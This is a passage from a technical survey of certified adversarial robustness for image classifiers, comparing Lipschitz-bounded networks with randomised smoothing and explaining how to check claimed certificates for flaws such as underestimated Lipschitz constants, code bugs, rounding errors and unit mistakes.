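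On CIFAR-10, the smaller LipNeXt has almost the same clean accuracy as BRONet and a higher CRA at every radius. Parameter count explains little of the difference in CRA between models with different designs. On Tiny-ImageNet, SLL has 17 times as many parameters as the smaller LipNeXt, but its CRA at 36/255 is almost nine percentage points lower.

Differences of a few points between papers are weak evidence that one architecture is better. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 108/255, Losch and colleagues reported 51.3% certified accuracy for an SLL network with the same clean accuracy of 73.3%. That certified accuracy is higher than any in the table at that radius. On Tiny-ImageNet at 36/255, Hu, Zou and colleagues had reported 30.3% for their own LiResNet, compared with 26.2% here.

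For ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt for each test radius. Each cell in the last two columns gives clean accuracy, then CRA.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Trained for 36/255 | Trained for radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51M | No | 45.6%, 35.0% | 18.8%, 14.2% |
| LiResNet++ (a later version) | 83M | Yes | 49.0%, 38.3% | – |
| BRONet | 86M | No | 49.3%, 37.6% | – |
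| BRONet | 86M | Yes | 52.3%, 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt | 1B | No | 55.9%, 40.3% | 40.2%, 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2B | No | 57.0%, 41.2% | 41.0%, 22.4% |

LipNeXt has 40 times as many parameters as the LiResNet it beats by 8 points at radius 1, so that gain reflects both size and design. Hu and colleagues also report a 3-point gain at radius 36/255, but that comparison excludes the BRONet that used generated images. LipNeXt leads that network by only half a point, despite having more than twenty times as many parameters.

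### Trading clean accuracy for a larger radius

Whether AOL or BRONet is better on CIFAR-10 depends on the radius an application needs. AOL's clean accuracy is ten points lower than BRONet's, and its certified robust accuracy (CRA) is 6.6 points lower at a radius of 36/255. The CRA gap shrinks to 0.8 points at 72/255, and AOL leads by 6.5 points at 108/255. At that radius, AOL certifies 68% of the images it classifies correctly, while BRONet certifies 52%.

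Training for a large radius reduces clean accuracy more on ImageNet. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt trained for radius 1 has clean accuracy 16 points lower than the one trained for radius 36/255.

Prach and Lampert showed that the loss alone can move a network from one extreme to the other. They trained one 1-Lipschitz architecture with a loss that divides each image's scores by s + t, where s is the standard deviation of the scores and t is a setting. With t = 0, multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change the loss, so the network can reach a low loss with tiny margins, which a positive t penalises.

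| Setting t | Clean accuracy | CRA at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 76.8% | 61.7% |

The first network nearly matches the clean accuracy of ordinary networks, even though it leaves out the standard batch normalisation and max pooling, as 1-Lipschitz networks do. A 1-Lipschitz architecture therefore doesn't have to reduce clean accuracy. Clean accuracy falls when the loss also requires margins large enough to certify. No value of t gave good results on both measures.

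### Randomised smoothing at a radius of 1

Smoothing still certifies more ImageNet images at radius 1 than Lipschitz-bounded networks do. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues had already reached a CRA of 37% at that radius with a clean accuracy of 57%, while LipNeXt has a CRA of 22.4% and a clean accuracy of 41.0%. Hu and colleagues note that later methods improved smoothing by using diffusion models, a kind of image generator, to remove the added noise before classification.

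The comparison is imperfect because smoothed certificates are only probabilistic and, according to Hu, Zou and colleagues, researchers typically test smoothing on just 1% of the ImageNet validation set, or 500 images. Cohen and colleagues measured 110 seconds per image, so one GPU would take about 64 days to certify all 50,000. But a CRA of 37% on 500 images has a sampling error of about four points either way, much less than the gap of almost 15 points.

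The published results at radius 1 therefore favour smoothing for anyone who can accept a small chance of error and thousands of passes per image.

### Larger networks

Hu and colleagues measured the effect of size on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. They made LipNeXt wider (more channels) or deeper (more blocks). Each cell gives clean accuracy, then CRA at radius 1. The models in each row have about twice as many parameters as those in the row above.

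| Approximate parameters | Depth 32, increasing width | Width 2,048, increasing depth |
|---|---|---|
| 64M | 40.5%, 22.9% | 30.7%, 22.4% |
| 128M | 43.5%, 24.5% | 43.5%, 24.7% |
| 256M | 45.8%, 26.2% | 45.8%, 26.2% (the same network) |
| 512M | 48.5%, 28.2% | 47.0%, 26.9% |
| 1B | 51.7%, 30.0% | 47.5%, 26.8% |

Doubling the parameters by widening the network added 1.6 to 2.0 points of CRA each time, with no sign of levelling off. Depth seemed to stop helping after 64 blocks. In a comparison with the parameters fixed at one billion, 32 blocks gave the best result.

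An unexplained discrepancy weakens the evidence about depth. The network with 128 blocks and a width of 2,048 also appears in the comparison at one billion parameters, with a clean accuracy of 50.1% and a CRA of 28.9%. These figures are 2.6 and 2.1 points higher than those in the table, though the configuration seems to be the same. With the higher CRA, going from 64 to 128 blocks would add 2 points instead of nothing. The discrepancy is also larger than the gain from any single doubling of width.

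On the full ImageNet dataset, going from one to two billion parameters doubled the training time per epoch and raised CRA by 0.9 points at radius 36/255 and 1.3 points at radius 1. If every further doubling added 0.9 points at 36/255, reaching 50% CRA at that radius would take about ten more doublings, to roughly two trillion parameters. One doubling is too little evidence for a forecast, but it suggests that closing the gap through size alone would take a lot of compute.

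### More training data

To isolate the effect of data, Prach and Lampert trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10. They made proportionally more passes through the smaller subsets, so every network received the same amount of computation. Each doubling of the training set raised CRA at 36/255 by about five points.

The same experiment on MNIST and CIFAR-100 suggests that CRA follows an S-shaped curve as the number of training images grows. It stays near chance with very few images, then rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of images, and levels off as it approaches 100%. Longer training on a fixed number of images helped much less, and its benefit faded.

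Prach and Lampert offer an intuitive explanation for the logarithm, without proving it. A network's prediction for a test image may depend mainly on a fixed number of the most similar training images. If so, the chance that the n-th training image is among them is proportional to 1/n. The sum of these chances from n to 2n is about the same for any n, so each doubling of the training set adds about the same number of useful neighbours.

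They also found that a convolutional network and a fully connected one had very similar CRA after long training. The assumptions built into convolutions help a great deal with ordinary accuracy. If they help much less with certified accuracy, a network has to learn more from the data.

Generated images can provide some of that data. The next table shows CIFAR results when training includes images from a diffusion model. Lai and colleagues reported the first seven rows.

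| Layer or network | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 CRA at 36/255 | CIFAR-10 CRA at 108/255 | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 CRA at 36/255 | CIFAR-100 CRA at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT | 85.7% | 76.4% | 52.2% | 59.4% | 47.6% | 26.3% |
| Cholesky | 85.4% | 76.6% | 53.3% | 59.4% | 47.4% | 26.9% |
| SLL | 85.6% | 76.8% | 53.3% | 59.4% | 47.6% | 27.0% |
| Cayley | 86.7% | 77.7% | 54.3% | 61.1% | 48.7% | 27.5% |
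| LiResNet's regularisation | 86.7% | 78.1% | 54.2% | 61.1% | 48.9% | 27.6% |
| SOC | 86.6% | 78.2% | 54.1% | 60.9% | 48.9% | 27.8% |
| BRO | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% | 61.6% | 49.1% | 27.2% |
| LipNeXt, 256M | 88.2% | 79.2% | 54.9% | 62.1% | 51.2% | 27.5% |
| LipNeXt, 512M | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% | 63.6% | 55.2% | 28.3% |

The first seven rows differ by less than two points in CRA at 36/255. Without generated images, the seven layer types that Prach and colleagues compared differed by about five points on CIFAR-10. With enough data and computation, the choice of layer seems to matter mainly for speed and memory.

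The extra images raise both clean accuracy and CRA. For a BRO network with 68 million parameters on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rises from 81.6% to 87.2%, CRA at 36/255 from 70.6% to 78.3%, and CRA at 108/255 from 42.5% to 54.5%. With the extra images, the BRO network exceeds AOL's earlier result at 108/255 by more than five points, and its clean accuracy is almost 16 points higher.

Generated images probably help less than the same number of real ones would. Prach and Lampert report that LiResNet was trained with a million generated images, which made the CIFAR-10 training set 21 times as large. That is 4.4 doublings, which would add 22 points at five points each, but LiResNet's CRA rose by only about eight, from 69.8% to 78.1%. The shortfall may come partly from the curve levelling off and partly from the quality of the images. In Prach and Lampert's own experiments, adding more generated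 images also brought diminishing gains when the network stayed the same size.

The generated images also bring in information from outside CIFAR-10. A model trained on 940 million images helped to filter them. These results therefore don't show what a network can learn from the 50,000 original images alone.

The last row of the table needs confirmation. Doubling LipNeXt's size raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 4.5 points, almost to the level of an ordinary network, but raised CRA at 108/255 by only 0.9 points.

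On CIFAR-100, the certified radii have an unusual distribution. CRA at 72/255 is 39.2%. Another 16.0% of test images are correctly classified with a radius between 36/255 and 72/255, and only 8.4% with a smaller one. For every other network in the table, these last two shares differ by less than two points. Hu and colleagues don't explain the larger difference here, and their ablations use the 256-million-parameter model.

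### Underfitting and robust overfitting

A low CRA on test images can come from underfitting or robust overfitting, and comparing it with the CRA on training images shows which. If the training CRA is also low, the network is underfitted and needs more capacity or longer training. If the training CRA is much higher, the network has overfitted and needs more data or stronger regularisation.

Hu and colleagues say that earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks often underfit even CIFAR-100. But Prach and Lampert found that capacity wasn't the main limit on CIFAR-10. Their 1-Lipschitz convolutional network had a certified robust accuracy of 93% on training images and 62% on test images.

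They then tried to overfit, with 3,000 passes through the data, no random changes to the images and a loss that required a large margin. A fully connected network reached almost perfect CRA on its training images even at radius 1, about seven times the usual radius, but did much worse on test images. Larger networks may still be useful, because a network with enough capacity for 50,000 images may be too small for millions.

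LipNeXt shows signs of overfitting on CIFAR-10 when trained without generated images. Increasing the network from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered CRA at 108/255 by 2.6 points. On Tiny-ImageNet, the same increase raised clean accuracy and CRA at every radius. Adding generated images to the CIFAR-10 training set raised the larger network's CRA at 108/255 from 43.3% to 54.9%, which supports Hu and colleagues' view that the small dataset was the problem.

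On ImageNet, both measures were still rising at two billion parameters, as one would expect if the networks underfit. CRA on the training images would show whether they do, but Hu and colleagues don't report it.

### When accuracy and robustness conflict

In some simple problems, no classifier can be both fully accurate and robust. Suppose each input consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for class A and −1 for class B in 95% of cases, with the signs swapped in the other 5%. The second is always 0.05 for A and −0.05 for B.

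A classifier that uses only the second number is always right, but a perturbation slightly larger than 0.05 changes its prediction, while one that uses only the first is right 95% of the time and withstands any perturbation smaller than 1. A perfectly accurate classifier has to assign (1, 0.05) to A and (1, −0.05) to B. These inputs are only 0.1 apart, as are the two whose first number is −1. Every perfectly accurate classifier therefore has zero robust accuracy at a radius of 0.1.

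Tsipras and co-authors published an influential argument of this kind in 2018. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) describes it as a result about linear classifiers. In the example above, the conflict affects every classifier because inputs of different classes lie so close together.

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) gives the general form of this limit. For a finite set of images and a classifier that outputs a probability for each class, an image's weight here means the lowest probability that its correct class receives anywhere within distance ε of the image. If a point lies within ε of several images, each of a different class, the weights of those images can add up to at most 1, because the class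 probabilities at that point add up to 1. The largest average weight that satisfies every such constraint is an upper limit on robust accuracy for a classifier of any architecture. In the example with two numbers, the limit at a radius of 0.1 is 95%.

If no balls of different classes meet, every weight can be 1 and the limit on robust accuracy is 100%. Two balls of radius ε meet only if their centres are at most 2ε apart. That distance is 0.28 for a radius of 36/255, 0.85 for 108/255 and 2 for a radius of 1. Huster and colleagues found that 95% of CIFAR-10 images lie at least 4.58 from any image of another class, so a classifier could reach at least 95% robust accuracy on the dataset at any of these radii.

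Yang and co-authors similarly replied in 2020 that the classes in image datasets lie further apart than the radii researchers test. Like the earlier nearest-neighbour arguments, this guarantees a robust and accurate classifier only for the images in the dataset. Prach and Lampert add that people recognise images accurately despite such small perturbations, which suggests that such a classifier exists for new images too.

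A conflict can also arise because the permitted classifiers are too simple. Morris and colleagues cite a theorem by Nakkiran about linear classifiers on one particular problem:

robust error + (clean error)^γ ≥ 1, for some γ > 0.

If γ were 0.5, a clean error of 1% would imply a robust error of at least 90%. Nakkiran concluded that robustness requires more complex classifiers, not that it is incompatible with accuracy.

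### How far robustness moves the best boundary

Morris and colleagues removed the restriction on complexity and asked how much the best robust classifier differs from the most accurate one. They considered two overlapping classes, so even the most accurate classifier makes mistakes. Its boundary lies where both classes are equally likely. The best robust classifier minimises the share of inputs that an adversary can get misclassified by moving them a distance of at most ε.

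Their theorem bounds the distance between the regions that the two classifiers assign to a class. Within any bounded part of the input space, this distance is at most C · ε if the most accurate classifier's boundary is smooth, and at most C · √ε if the boundary may have corners, where C depends on the data but not on ε. The theorem also requires the data density to be positive everywhere and the difference between the two densities to grow at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary.

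For example, suppose inputs are single numbers, 75% of them from a class centred at −1 and 25% from a class centred at 1, both normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The most accurate boundary is at 0.55, where clean accuracy is 87.3%. For ε = 0.1, the best robust boundary is at 0.61, and clean accuracy falls by 0.03 percentage points. For ε = 0.5, the boundary moves to 1.10, and clean accuracy falls by 2.1 points. The loss is small at first because the boundary moves through a region where both classes are almost equally likely, so nearly as many predictions become right as become wrong.

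The theorem makes it less plausible that certifying small radii must greatly reduce accuracy, but it doesn't predict how much accuracy a neural network would lose. It covers two classes, allows any boundary and measures distance between regions instead of accuracy. C may also be too large for the bound to be informative at a radius of 36/255.

With finite data, the theorem requires on the order of ε^(−kd) training examples for d-dimensional inputs, where k is between 1.5 and 3. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 dimensions, and a radius of ε = 36/255, this number has more than 3,900 digits even with k = 1.5.

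### Does robustness require more parameters?

The law of robustness connects robustness to network size. According to *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026), Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021 that a function needs on the order of n · d parameters to fit n training examples of d dimensions each while keeping its Lipschitz constant moderate. Without a limit on its Lipschitz constant, it needs far fewer. For CIFAR-10, n · d is about 154 million.

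This figure isn't a practical minimum. Prach and Lampert's fully connected network fitted the CIFAR-10 training set with large certified radii using only about 70 million weights. The law gives only an order of magnitude, and it assumes a well-spread input distribution and noisy labels that the network fits to below the noise level. CIFAR-10's labels are mostly unambiguous, so the network has less noise to fit. The law also covers only training examples, so a network with n · d parameters may not be robust on new ones.

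More and colleagues extended this line of work to test performance. Let v be the variance of the label noise, T the average squared error on clean training examples and L the function's Lipschitz constant. They show that

robust test error − robust training error ≥ v − (√T + L · ε)².

A perturbation can increase the root-mean-square error on the training set by at most L · ε. On new data, no function can have an average squared error below v, the variance of the label noise. For example, if v = 0.25, the mean squared training error T = 0.01, L = 1 and ε = 0.141, the robust test error exceeds the robust training error by at least 0.19. Fitting noisy labels with a smooth function therefore produces robust overfitting. If the labels contain no noise, v is 0 and the inequality does not imply a gap.

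They combine this inequality with a measure of how many different functions have Lipschitz constant L. They conclude that, for any bounded input distribution, L must grow at least in proportion to n^(1/d), the same rate as in earlier work on fitting the training set. However, the result barely constrains L when d is as large as it is for CIFAR-10, where n^(1/d) is only 1.004 and doubling the number of images raises it by 0.02%.

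For functions that already have a small robust error, the bound on L also depends on the perturbation radius. This version applies only if the function fits the labels better than the noise level by more than a constant times n^(−1/d), which is almost 1 for CIFAR-10, so no function meets the condition unless the constant is small. The paper has no experiments, and its theorems cover squared error, not the cross-entropy that classifiers normally use.

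### Why robust learning may need more data

Prach and Lampert prove that a robust classifier can exist and still be impossible to learn from a realistic amount of data. For a training set of n examples, they construct inputs with d = ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7 coordinates. Each coordinate except the last is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. An unknown rule assigns a class to each combination of these ±1 values, and the last coordinate is a tiny number δ for one class and −δ for the other.

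Learning an accurate classifier is easy, since the sign of the last coordinate always gives the class. A robust classifier also exists, which rounds the other coordinates to 1 or −1 and applies the rule to them, so no perturbation smaller than 1 affects it. But an adversary can set the last coordinate to zero, so anyone who wants a robust classifier and doesn't know the rule has to learn it from examples.

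With 50,000 examples, d is 23 and the first 22 coordinates have about 4.2 million combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them. If every possible rule is equally likely, the examples give no information about the other combinations, so any learning method is right only half the time on those. Its robust accuracy is therefore below 51% on average.

Images have far more structure than the data in the theorem, where neighbouring combinations have unrelated labels. Similar images usually belong to the same class, so Prach and Lampert looked for a milder version of the problem in CIFAR-10. They used principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions in the data and orders them by how much the images vary along them. They kept only some of the 3,072 directions and trained an ordinary network and a 1-Lipschitz network on the reduced data.

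| Directions kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network, test accuracy | 1-Lipschitz network, training CRA | 1-Lipschitz network, test CRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 64% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 89% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 65% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 93% | 62% |

The directions after the 512th contain only 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network can use them to classify 85% of test images correctly. A 1-Lipschitz network can hardly use them, because it can't amplify such small differences into sufficient margins. It has to rely on the directions with more variance, and the first 16 of these are easy to fit but generalise poorly. An ordinary network can use both, which helps explain why it learns more from the same images.

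The experiment shows that robust classification is harder on CIFAR-10, but it doesn't measure how many images it would take. Prach and Lampert roughly estimated this for the simplest robust method, which gives each image the class of its nearest training image. They estimated that CIFAR-10 behaves as if it had about 28 dimensions, based on how quickly nearest neighbours get closer as the dataset grows. Halving the typical distance to the nearest neighbour would then take about 270 million (2²⁸) times as many images, and reducing it to about 1 would take at least 10³¹ images. Neural networks need far fewer, since they already certify more than 70% of CIFAR-10 test images at 36/255 after training on 50,000.

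## Checking a claimed certificate

Anyone with a trained model can check its claimed certified robust accuracy (CRA) without repeating the training. Most checks need only the weights, the certification code and some test images. The Lipschitz bound is a sensible place to start because every certified radius depends on it.

### Is the constant an upper bound?

Dividing the margin by an underestimate of the Lipschitz constant gives a radius that is too large. Power iteration produces an underestimate whenever it stops early, because each estimate is the factor by which the matrix stretches one vector, and that factor can't exceed the norm. Tobler and colleagues add that the method may not converge if the random starting vector is perpendicular to the direction that the matrix stretches most.

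Gram iteration, which Delattre and co-authors introduced in 2023, approaches the norm from above:

1. Replace the matrix M with MᵀM, and repeat this n times.
2. Compute the Frobenius norm of the result, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
3. Take the 2ⁿ-th root.

Each round squares all the singular values. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it is never smaller than the largest one. The final root undoes the repeated squaring. The estimate quickly becomes accurate because squaring widens the ratio between the largest singular value and the others.

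The table compares the two methods on the matrix diag(1, 0.9), whose spectral norm is 1. Power iteration starts from a vector halfway between the axes.

| Rounds | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.951 | 1.345 |
| 1 | 0.962 | 1.134 |
| 2 | 0.971 | 1.046 |
| 3 | 0.979 | 1.011 |
| 4 | 0.985 | 1.001 |

Ten of these layers in a row have a true Lipschitz constant of 1. After four rounds, the power iteration estimates multiply to 0.86, which makes every certified radius 16% too large. The Gram iteration estimates multiply to 1.01, which makes the radii 1% smaller than they could be. For a matrix with r nonzero singular values, n rounds of Gram iteration overestimate the norm by a factor of at most r^(1/2ⁿ⁺¹). With 128 singular values and 11 rounds, the overestimate is at most 0.12%.

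A penalty in the training loss doesn't give an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, and neither does a constraint checked only on samples during training, like the one Khan and colleagues use. A claimed certificate fails this check if its radius is the margin divided by the target constant from training instead of one computed from the finished weights. Running Gram iteration on the saved weights of a penalised network gives a valid bound for its linear layers. A bound for the whole network must also multiply in the constants of the activations, pooling and any normalisation layers.

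The margin's divisor must also match the kind of bound. If L only bounds each score separately, dividing the margin by √2 · L instead of 2L makes the certified radius 41% too large.

Gradient ascent can also quickly disprove a claimed Lipschitz constant L by finding two inputs whose scores differ by more than L times the distance between them. One such pair is enough, but failing to find one does not prove that the constant is valid.

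### Does the code match the theorem?

A robustness certificate can be wrong even when the theorem behind it is correct, if the program doesn't compute what the theorem requires. Tobler and colleagues found three ways to make the certification program for GloRo, a training method by Leino and colleagues, certify predictions that are not robust.

The most damaging flaw is in the program's power iteration. After each round, the program divides the vector by its length plus 10⁻⁹, a term added to avoid dividing by zero. When a layer's weights are very small, this term is larger than the length, so the vector shrinks each round and the program underestimates the norm. For a layer with a single weight of 10⁻⁵, the program computed a constant about 6% too low.

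To exploit this flaw, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network to 98.45% accuracy, then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. The two changes cancel, so the network was as fragile as before, but the program computed a tiny Lipschitz constant. It reported a CRA of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified test images, so at least 86% of the certificates were false. Someone could use the same trick to publish a fragile model whose certificate appears to hold when others run the official code.

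The second flaw, mentioned earlier, is that the program mishandles tied scores. When it looks for the most threatening rival class, it excludes every class whose score equals the winner's, although it should exclude only the winner. If all the scores are equal, no rival is left.

The third flaw comes from the limits of 32-bit numbers. For a network with two weights of about 10⁻³⁸, the program rounded the Lipschitz bound to zero and certified every input at every radius.

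Tobler and colleagues reported the two coding errors to the developers and wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about the code. The tool verified that whenever the certifier certifies a list of scores at a given radius, every input that produces those scores is robust at that radius. The certifier uses Gram iteration, calculates with exact fractions and rounds square roots up. Tobler and colleagues compared it with GloRo's program on three networks trained with GloRo.

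| Dataset and radius | Clean accuracy | CRA, verified certifier | CRA, GloRo's program | Time to compute the verified bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.40% | 95.41% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.54% | 79.57% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 57.7% | 35.95% | 36.17% | 19 hours |

The program computes the bounds once, and each certificate then takes about 8 milliseconds. The two programs differ by at most 0.22 percentage points, which suggests the flaws matter mainly when someone chooses weights or inputs to exploit them. The verified certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, which explains the low accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its proof also assumes that the network itself computes without rounding errors.

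Formal verification takes far more work than writing the program, but anyone can test for the three flaws. A certifier should reject an input whose scores are all equal. Halving one layer and doubling the next should leave all certified radii unchanged. The certifier should also compute the correct Lipschitz constant for a single linear layer with known singular values, even when the layer's weights are tiny.

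### Can rounding errors break the guarantee?

Rounding errors can make a computed radius slightly larger than the one the theorem gives. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) presents an attack that searches for adversarial examples between the two radii. For a linear classifier, the attack moves the input straight towards the decision boundary by the computed radius. It then tries many nearby perturbations that differ only in their last digits.

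Computing the length of a perturbation also involves rounding, so Jin and colleagues counted successes in two ways, first with the length from ordinary arithmetic and then, for linear classifiers, with a guaranteed upper limit on the true length. Every figure in the table should be zero, except those for randomised smoothing, which allows a failure probability of 0.1%.

| Classifier and certificate | Success, ordinary length | Success, upper limit on length |
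|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers with many inputs, exact radius | About 50% | About 5% |
| Linear classifiers for pairs of MNIST digits, exact radius, highest rate of 45 | 23.2% | 0.16% |
| Very small MNIST network, β-CROWN verifier | 2.6% | – |
| MNIST network with 100 hidden units, mixed-integer solver | 15.8% | – |
| MNIST, randomised smoothing, highest rate | 21.1% | – |

These results are relevant to Lipschitz certificates because the certified radius of a linear classifier is its score divided by its Lipschitz constant. Subtracting a small amount from every radius doesn't reliably solve the problem, because the rounding error depends on the data and the number of operations. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier that had adversarial examples within the certified radius even after reducing that radius by 0.1.

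They recommend interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit and always rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up. The lower limit of the computed radius is then a valid certified radius. With this change, their attack on random linear classifiers never succeeded.

In deep networks, the certified radius is usually well below the true distance to the boundary, so an error in the thirteenth decimal place would rarely put an adversarial example inside the radius. Rounding to bfloat16, the 16-bit format Hu and colleagues used to train LipNeXt, is a more serious concern because it can change a number by up to 0.4%. A CIFAR-10 image whose values have a root mean square of 0.5 has a length of about 28, and orthogonal layers preserve that length. Rounding a representation of that length once could move it by up to 0.11 and reduce the margin by up to 0.15.

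Two such roundings in the worst direction would eliminate the 0.20 margin that a certificate at 36/255 requires. In practice, rounding errors mostly cancel, but a proof has to cover the worst case. Restoring the orthogonality of LipNeXt's weights after every epoch limits errors in the weights but not the rounding of representations at prediction time.

It is an open question how much the certified radii of low-precision networks would shrink if the proof included every rounding error. Computing the certificates with a 64-bit copy of the network removes almost all the error, but those certificates apply to the copy, not to a deployed 16-bit version.

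### Are the units right?

Most image classifiers normalise their inputs by subtracting a mean μ from each pixel value and dividing by a standard deviation s. This preprocessing is the first layer of the classifier. Subtracting μ doesn't change the distances between inputs, but dividing by s multiplies them by 1/s. A network with Lipschitz bound L on normalised inputs therefore has the bound L/s on the original pixels, by the composition rule that Brau and colleagues use for layers.

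With s = 0.25, the bound is four times as large. A 1-Lipschitz network with a margin of 0.35 has a certified radius of 0.247 in normalised units but only 0.062 in pixel units. Its prediction is therefore not certified at a pixel radius of 36/255 (0.141), though it would appear to be if the normalised radius were mistaken for a pixel radius. If a program omits the factor for a test set, the CRA it reports for a radius of 36/255 is the CRA for a radius of 9/255.

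When the colour channels have different standard deviations, the smallest one determines the factor, because an adversary can put the whole perturbation into that channel. With deviations of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, the factor is 5. Some programs instead normalise each image by its own standard deviation. No single factor is valid for every image in that case, because the standard deviation of a low-contrast image can be arbitrarily close to zero.

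Resizing changes distances too. Enlarging a 32 × 32 image to 64 × 64 by repeating every pixel four times doubles all ℓ2 distances, because each squared difference appears four times. A certified radius of 0.20 on the enlarged images is therefore 0.10 on the originals.

One can detect these errors by applying a perturbation of known length to the raw pixels, running the complete preprocessing on both the original and perturbed images, and measuring the distance between the resulting network inputs. The Lipschitz bound must account for any increase over the perturbation's original length.

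### Does any attack succeed inside the certified radius?

An adversarial example inside a certified radius refutes the certificate. The most direct test is to attack each certified image with a perturbation slightly smaller than its certified radius, measured in the same norm. The attack should target the complete classifier, including preprocessing, and keep pixel values within their valid range. If the attack succeeds, the tester should recompute the perturbation's length with high precision to confirm that it doesn't exceed the radius.

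Many successful attacks point to a wrong bound, a coding error or a missing scale factor. The manipulated MNIST network would have failed this test, because attacks at a radius of 1.58 reduced its accuracy to about 13% or less, compared with the reported CRA of 98.42%. A few successes in the last decimal places suggest rounding errors.

A certificate may be wrong even if no attack succeeds, because an attack too weak to break an uncertified defence is also too weak to reveal a false certificate. Khan and colleagues recount that a test of 49 published defences with AutoAttack found robust accuracy lower than originally reported in all but one case, and more than 30 percentage points lower in eight.

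Attacks also help measure how loose a valid certificate is. A tighter proof could raise the CRA at most to the empirical robust accuracy. For the networks that Fazlyab and colleagues trained for large radii, the gap between the two was 8.1 points on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 and 24.6 points on MNIST at 1.58. Part of each gap may come from adversarial examples that the attack missed rather than from a loose certificate.

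Tobler and colleagues compared their certificates with several attacks on the MNIST network in the table above. They certified 95.74% of the test predictions, including incorrect ones, at a radius of 0.3, and the attacks failed to change 97.46%. Better proofs for this network could therefore raise the certified share by at most 1.72 percentage points.

Certified robust accuracy (CRA) and accuracy under attack must be compared at the same radius. The network that Chiron and colleagues trained with L = 4 has a CRA ten points above its accuracy under AutoAttack. That would normally prove an error, but the attack used a larger radius than the certificate, so the two numbers don't contradict each other.

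### Does the guarantee fit the threat?

A valid ℓ2 certificate covers every perturbation up to a certain length, including ones that no known attack would find. It covers the changes that matter in an application only if they are no longer than that. Some simple changes to a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values between 0 and 1 have the following lengths.

| Change to the image | ℓ2 length | Inside a radius of 36/255 (0.141)? |
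|---|---|---|
| Rounding every value to the nearest of 256 brightness levels | At most 0.109 | Yes |
| Making every value brighter by 0.05 | 2.8 | No |
| Covering a 5 × 5 patch, with a change of 0.5 in each value | 4.3 | No |

A small sticker thus changes an image by about thirty times the usual certified radius, and moving or rotating an object typically changes many more pixels. The certificate doesn't cover such changes, so they may or may not fool the classifier. Someone judging a claim can list the changes they expect, measure their lengths on real images and compare them with the certified radii. If the lengths are much larger, the application needs a different guarantee.

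A segmentation network may also need a different guarantee, such as a bound on how many pixel labels an adversary could change at once. Counting the pixels whose own certified radius is below ε gives a valid but pessimistic bound, because it assumes that the adversary can use the full perturbation against each pixel separately.

*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* gives a tighter bound. If pixel i has certified radius R_i, changing its label requires moving its scores by at least L · R_i. The scores of different pixels are separate entries in the network's output, so under the ℓ2 norm the squares of these movements add up. A perturbation of length ε can move the whole output by at most L · ε. It can therefore change the labels of a group of pixels only if

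the sum of R_i² over the group ≤ ε².

The largest number of labels that could change is the number of squared radii that can be added, smallest first, before the total exceeds ε². Suppose an image has five correctly classified pixels with radii of 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.15, and ε is 0.141. Four of the radii are below ε, so the separate certificates guarantee only one correct pixel. The first three squares add up to 0.0125, which is below ε² = 0.0199, but adding the fourth gives 0.0225. At most three labels can change, so at least two pixels stay correct.

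The same calculation can find how large a perturbation must be to change a given number of labels. In this example, changing four labels takes a perturbation of at least √0.0225 = 0.15. The sum can also cover only selected pixels, such as those that show pedestrians. The bound is still conservative, because it allows any change in the output of length up to L · ε, including changes that no perturbation of the image can cause.

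The method needs one pass through the network and a sort. It certified 1,024 × 1,024 Cityscapes images in less than 0.1 seconds each, about 600 times faster than randomised smoothing with comparable certificates. One smoothing method that uses the local structure of segmentation networks took 1,204 seconds per image.

An ℓ2 radius is often meaningless for text, because an attacker replaces whole characters or words. If the certified radius is smaller than the distance between the two closest character or word vectors, no text except the original lies within it, so the certificate doesn't protect against any substitution. Inserting one character at the beginning also shifts everything after it, which can produce a large ℓ2 distance even though the text has hardly changed.

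The edit-distance certificates of Abad Rocamora and co-authors avoid both problems by counting changed characters. Convolutional text models suit this measure because each unit in a layer takes a short window of text as input, so a single edit affects only the windows that contain it. Adding up a layer's outputs over all positions keeps the shift of the remaining text from changing the total. This limits how much one edit can change one class's lead over another.

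The certificate then works as it does for images, except that the radius is a whole number of edits. If the predicted class leads its closest rival by 1.4 and one edit can change any lead by at most 0.5, no two edits can change the prediction, but three might. The guarantee covers misspellings and small insertions, but not a paraphrase that keeps the meaning while changing dozens of characters.
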